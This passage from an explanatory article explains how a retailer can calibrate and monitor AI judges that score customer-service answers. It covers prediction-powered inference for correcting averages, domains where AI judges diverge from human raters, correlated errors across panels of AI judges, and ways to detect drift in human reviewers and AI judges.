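Further training also has limits. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) trained three models on human ratings of health advice in Indian languages. Before training, the models' scores had only about a third of the spread of human scores. Afterwards, the spread was about the same as the humans', but the average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. The models had learned to use the whole scale without learning much about which answers people preferred. One model reached 0.18 when it also saw human-rated examples while scoring, and rescaling didn't reproduce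 that gain. A more human-looking distribution of scores therefore wouldn't show the retailer that training had worked.

### Correcting an average

Sometimes the retailer doesn't need every score to be right. It may only want to know the average score its reviewers would have given if they had rated all million answers. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues described in 2023, estimates this from the AI's scores and a random sample with human ratings:

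corrected average = AI's average over all answers + average of (human score − AI score) in the sample

Suppose the AI judge's average score over the million answers is 64. In a random sample of 400, the reviewers' average is 72 and the AI's is 65. The AI is therefore 7 points too strict on average, and the corrected average for all the answers is 64 + 7, or 71. The AI's average is 1 point higher in the sample than over all the answers, which shows that the sample happened to contain better answers than usual. The reviewers' average of 72 is therefore slightly too high.

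The corrected average is also more precise than the reviewers' average alone. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 15, the reviewers' average has a margin of error of 1.5 points (1.96 × 15/√400). If the differences between human and AI scores have a standard deviation of 9, the corrected average has a margin of error of 0.9 points. To get that precision without the AI, reviewers would have to rate about 1,100 answers instead of 400.

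How much the AI's scores help depends on how well they predict human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for a refined version of the method, which relies less on the AI's scores when they are poor predictors:

equivalent number of human ratings = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human ratings, N is the number of AI scores and ρ is the correlation between the two on the same answers. With 400 human ratings, a million AI scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the sample is equivalent to about 667 human ratings. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using an AI judge with a ρ² below 0.2, because the benefit could almost disappear below that level in simulations.

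Kim instead started with the precision someone wants and calculated how many ratings they need. If the AI's scores explain 70% of the variation in human scores (ρ² = 0.7), 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI scores are as precise as 200 human ratings. With only 400 AI scores, the number of human ratings needed rises to 100. However many AI scores are available, it can't fall below 60, or 30% of 200, because the AI's scores leave 30% of the variation unexplained.

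Even that saving may be hard to achieve when the AI judge is no better than the system it assesses. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no method of removing bias can then cut the required number of correct answers by more than half. If the same language model writes and scores the retailer's answers, the retailer should expect to need more human ratings than Kim's example suggests.

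Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each group the retailer wants to compare, with a minimum of 15. At the recommended level, comparing 50 customer-service teams would take at least 1,500 ratings. The sample must be random and exclude any answers used to improve the AI judge, because those would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

The correction is needed even when the AI judge agrees closely with reviewers. Suppose the judge slightly overrates long answers and one team writes longer answers than another. With thousands of scores per team, even a tiny bias will look like a clear difference in quality. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement between the AI and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. A consistent judge with a small bias can be more misleading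 than a noisy one because there is less noise to hide the false difference.

Correcting the average doesn't correct individual scores. The kettle answer still has a score of 52, and the customer still gets an unnecessary call. Adding 7 points to every score wouldn't solve this either, because it would also raise the score of an agent who promised a refund against company policy. And if the reviewers are all 6 points too lenient, the corrected average will be 6 points too high, because the method relies on their ratings being correct.

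### Where AI judges depart furthest from people

The same AI judge can need very different corrections for different questions. Singh and colleagues at the software company Sprinklr compared human scores with those of two OpenAI models on 242 conversations with automated phone agents. People and models gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent handled the conversation. On two measures of safety (including whether the agent took proper care before an action it couldn't undo), average human scores were 3 to 6 times the models' scores for telecom conversations, but only 1.1 to 1.8 times for retail conversations.

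All three human raters gave high safety scores in telecom, so the gap didn't come from one unusual rater. If a company had measured the gap in telecom and applied the same correction to retail, its corrected retail scores would have been far too high. The figures compare averages over whole sets of conversations, so they don't show how often the models misjudged individual conversations. Those errors matter more for safety than the average does, because an AI judge's average can be correct even if it passes the few conversations that did serious harm.

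Mukherjee and colleagues found that AI judges do better when a criterion has a checkable answer. Five AI judges and three people rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Agreement between an AI judge and a person was 88% as high as agreement between two people on whether an answer met the requirements of the task, 66% as high on whether it contained invented information, and 58% as high on whether its language was acceptable.

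The retailer should therefore measure agreement separately for its policy, problem-solving and courtesy points. Agreement on the total score could be high even if the AI's courtesy scores bore little relation to the reviewers' scores.

### When the reviewers keep disagreeing

Reviewers sometimes still disagree after discussing an answer. Singh and colleagues had a fourth, senior rater decide when the other three differed widely on a conversation. That makes sense when the question has a correct answer, such as whether a refund was within the 30-day limit. But if three reviewers find a reply courteous and two find it cold, a senior reviewer can impose a decision but can't show that the others were mistaken.

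*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) kept the raters' disagreement instead. Five people rated 36 chatbot replies on several seven-point scales and wrote their reasons. For each new reply, the AI judge received the three most relevant of these examples, with all five people's ratings and reasons.

The AI judge did well where the people had agreed. For empathic language, the people's agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.94, and the AI's scores correlated at 0.97 with their average and were off by 0.4 points on average. For how human the chatbot seemed, alpha was only 0.59, the correlation was 0.54, and the AI was off by 2 points on average. Reani and colleagues didn't test an AI judge that saw only an agreed score for each example, so the results can't show whether keeping the disagreement helped. They do suggest that keeping the disagreement doesn't make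 an AI judge accurate on questions that divide people.

Arawjo recommends using an AI judge only for qualities that people can define well enough to reach substantial agreement, and having people rate the rest. At a million answers a day, the retailer can't have people rate courtesy on every answer. It could remove courtesy from the score that triggers follow-up calls and report it only as an average for each team, based on a human sample. If it keeps courtesy in that score, a manager should decide what counts as courteous and write it into the guide as company policy. The panel would then apply that policy instead of arguing about it again every week.

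### Replacing the reviewers with more AI judges

A panel of AI judges would cost far less than a panel of people, but its members tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli tested nine AI judges from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 1,000 questions from each of three sets.

On the main set, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When Kohli simulated nine independent models with the same individual error rates, their majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with only 72% for the real majority. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

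The obvious ways to make the models' errors more independent didn't work. Five models counted as 1.96 independent ones, and adding the other four raised that by only 0.22. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem either, since the two with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For six of the nine models, removing just that model made the majority verdict more accurate.

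Many of these questions were ambiguous, so in some of the shared errors the models may have reasonably read a sentence differently from the human majority that set the correct answer. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and as 1.99 on a different task with definite answers.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 models and found that they still counted as only about two independent ones. The models' votes reproduced the split in people's votes about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would have. A few extra human reviewers might therefore tell the retailer more about how customers would react to an answer than dozens of extra AI judges would.

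Choosing the models carefully can help somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A weaker model that makes different mistakes can be more useful than another strong one, and the same can be true of people. But finding the right swaps takes human-labelled cases, so this doesn't remove the need for reviewers.

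An AI panel can look as reliable as a human one even when its judgements differ from people's. On the two more subjective measures in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, the AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreed with people much less. The researchers estimated that on these measures, even an unlimited number of similar AI judges would not match human raters as well as another person did. On the checkable measure, two AI judges were enough to do so.

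Averaging is better at removing noise. When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores from the same large model, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%. Part of this gain came from counting ties for the highest score as mistakes, since averaging reduced the share of ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. Repeated scoring might still be a cheap improvement for a retailer whose AI judge gives the same answer 55 one day and 85 the next, but it won't help if the judge consistently misapplies the refund rule.

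If the retailer uses several AI judges, it should combine their verdicts in a simple way. Seven pass-or-fail verdicts can form 128 patterns, so 400 human-rated answers provide only about three examples per pattern, which is too few to learn what each pattern means. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared learning every pattern with simpler methods, such as a weighted average, on four real datasets. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. Learning every pattern worked better on artificial data where the right answer depended on a particular combination of six verdicts, but only with enough human labels.

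An AI panel is therefore most useful for reducing noise and choosing which answers people should review. It can't be the standard for judging whether the AI is right, because its members may share the error the retailer is looking for.

### Noticing when the reviewers change

Human reviewers set the standard for everything else, so the retailer has to notice if that standard moves. A panel might gradually become more lenient, develop its own reading of a rule, or get used to the way the AI judge scores. The retailer could watch for this by using seeded cases, as exam boards do, and by giving some answers to more than one panel.

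Suppose 20 of the 400 answers each week are seeded cases with an expert's score. If a reviewer is typically off by 8 points, their average difference from the expert will vary by about 1.8 points from week to week (8/√20). The retailer will usually notice within a week if the reviewer becomes 5 points more lenient, but would need about six weeks to reliably detect a change of 2 points.

Overlapping panels can detect smaller differences. If two panels of five independent reviewers blindly rate the same 40 answers, chance differences between the panels' averages will typically be about 0.8 points. A lasting gap of 2 points would soon stand out, and no expert has to score the answers. But if both panels become more lenient at the same rate, the gap between them won't change. The retailer needs both checks to tell the possible causes apart:

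| Seeded cases | Answers that both panels rate | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| One panel's scores rise | A gap opens | That panel has become more lenient |
| Both panels' scores rise | No gap | Both panels have become more lenient, or the expert's scores are out of date |
| No change | A gap opens | The panels disagree about something the seeded cases don't cover |
| No change | No gap | Any new difference between reviewers and the AI judge comes from the AI or the mix of answers |

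Seeded cases become less useful over time because reviewers start to recognise them and company policy changes. The retailer should replace some every month and have the expert rescore the rest after any change in policy. It can also include answers that the same panel rated several months earlier. If the panel now gives them higher scores, its standard has changed, regardless of how the expert would score them.

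The AI judge can also change, for example when its developer replaces the model. In the surgical-feedback study, two other models applied the finished scoring guide. Their scores were within one point of the original model's about 90% of the time, but their average kappas with the original model were only 0.53 and 0.60. The retailer should therefore keep a set of human-rated answers that nobody uses to improve the judge, and have every new version score them before it replaces the old one.

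If reviewers and the AI judge agree more over time, the AI may have improved. But reviewers who read its scores and reasons every week may also have started to score answers the way it does, even if they still rate new answers blind. Some of the seeded cases should therefore be answers that the AI judge is known to score wrongly. If reviewers start to give those answers the AI's score, they are losing the ability to correct it.
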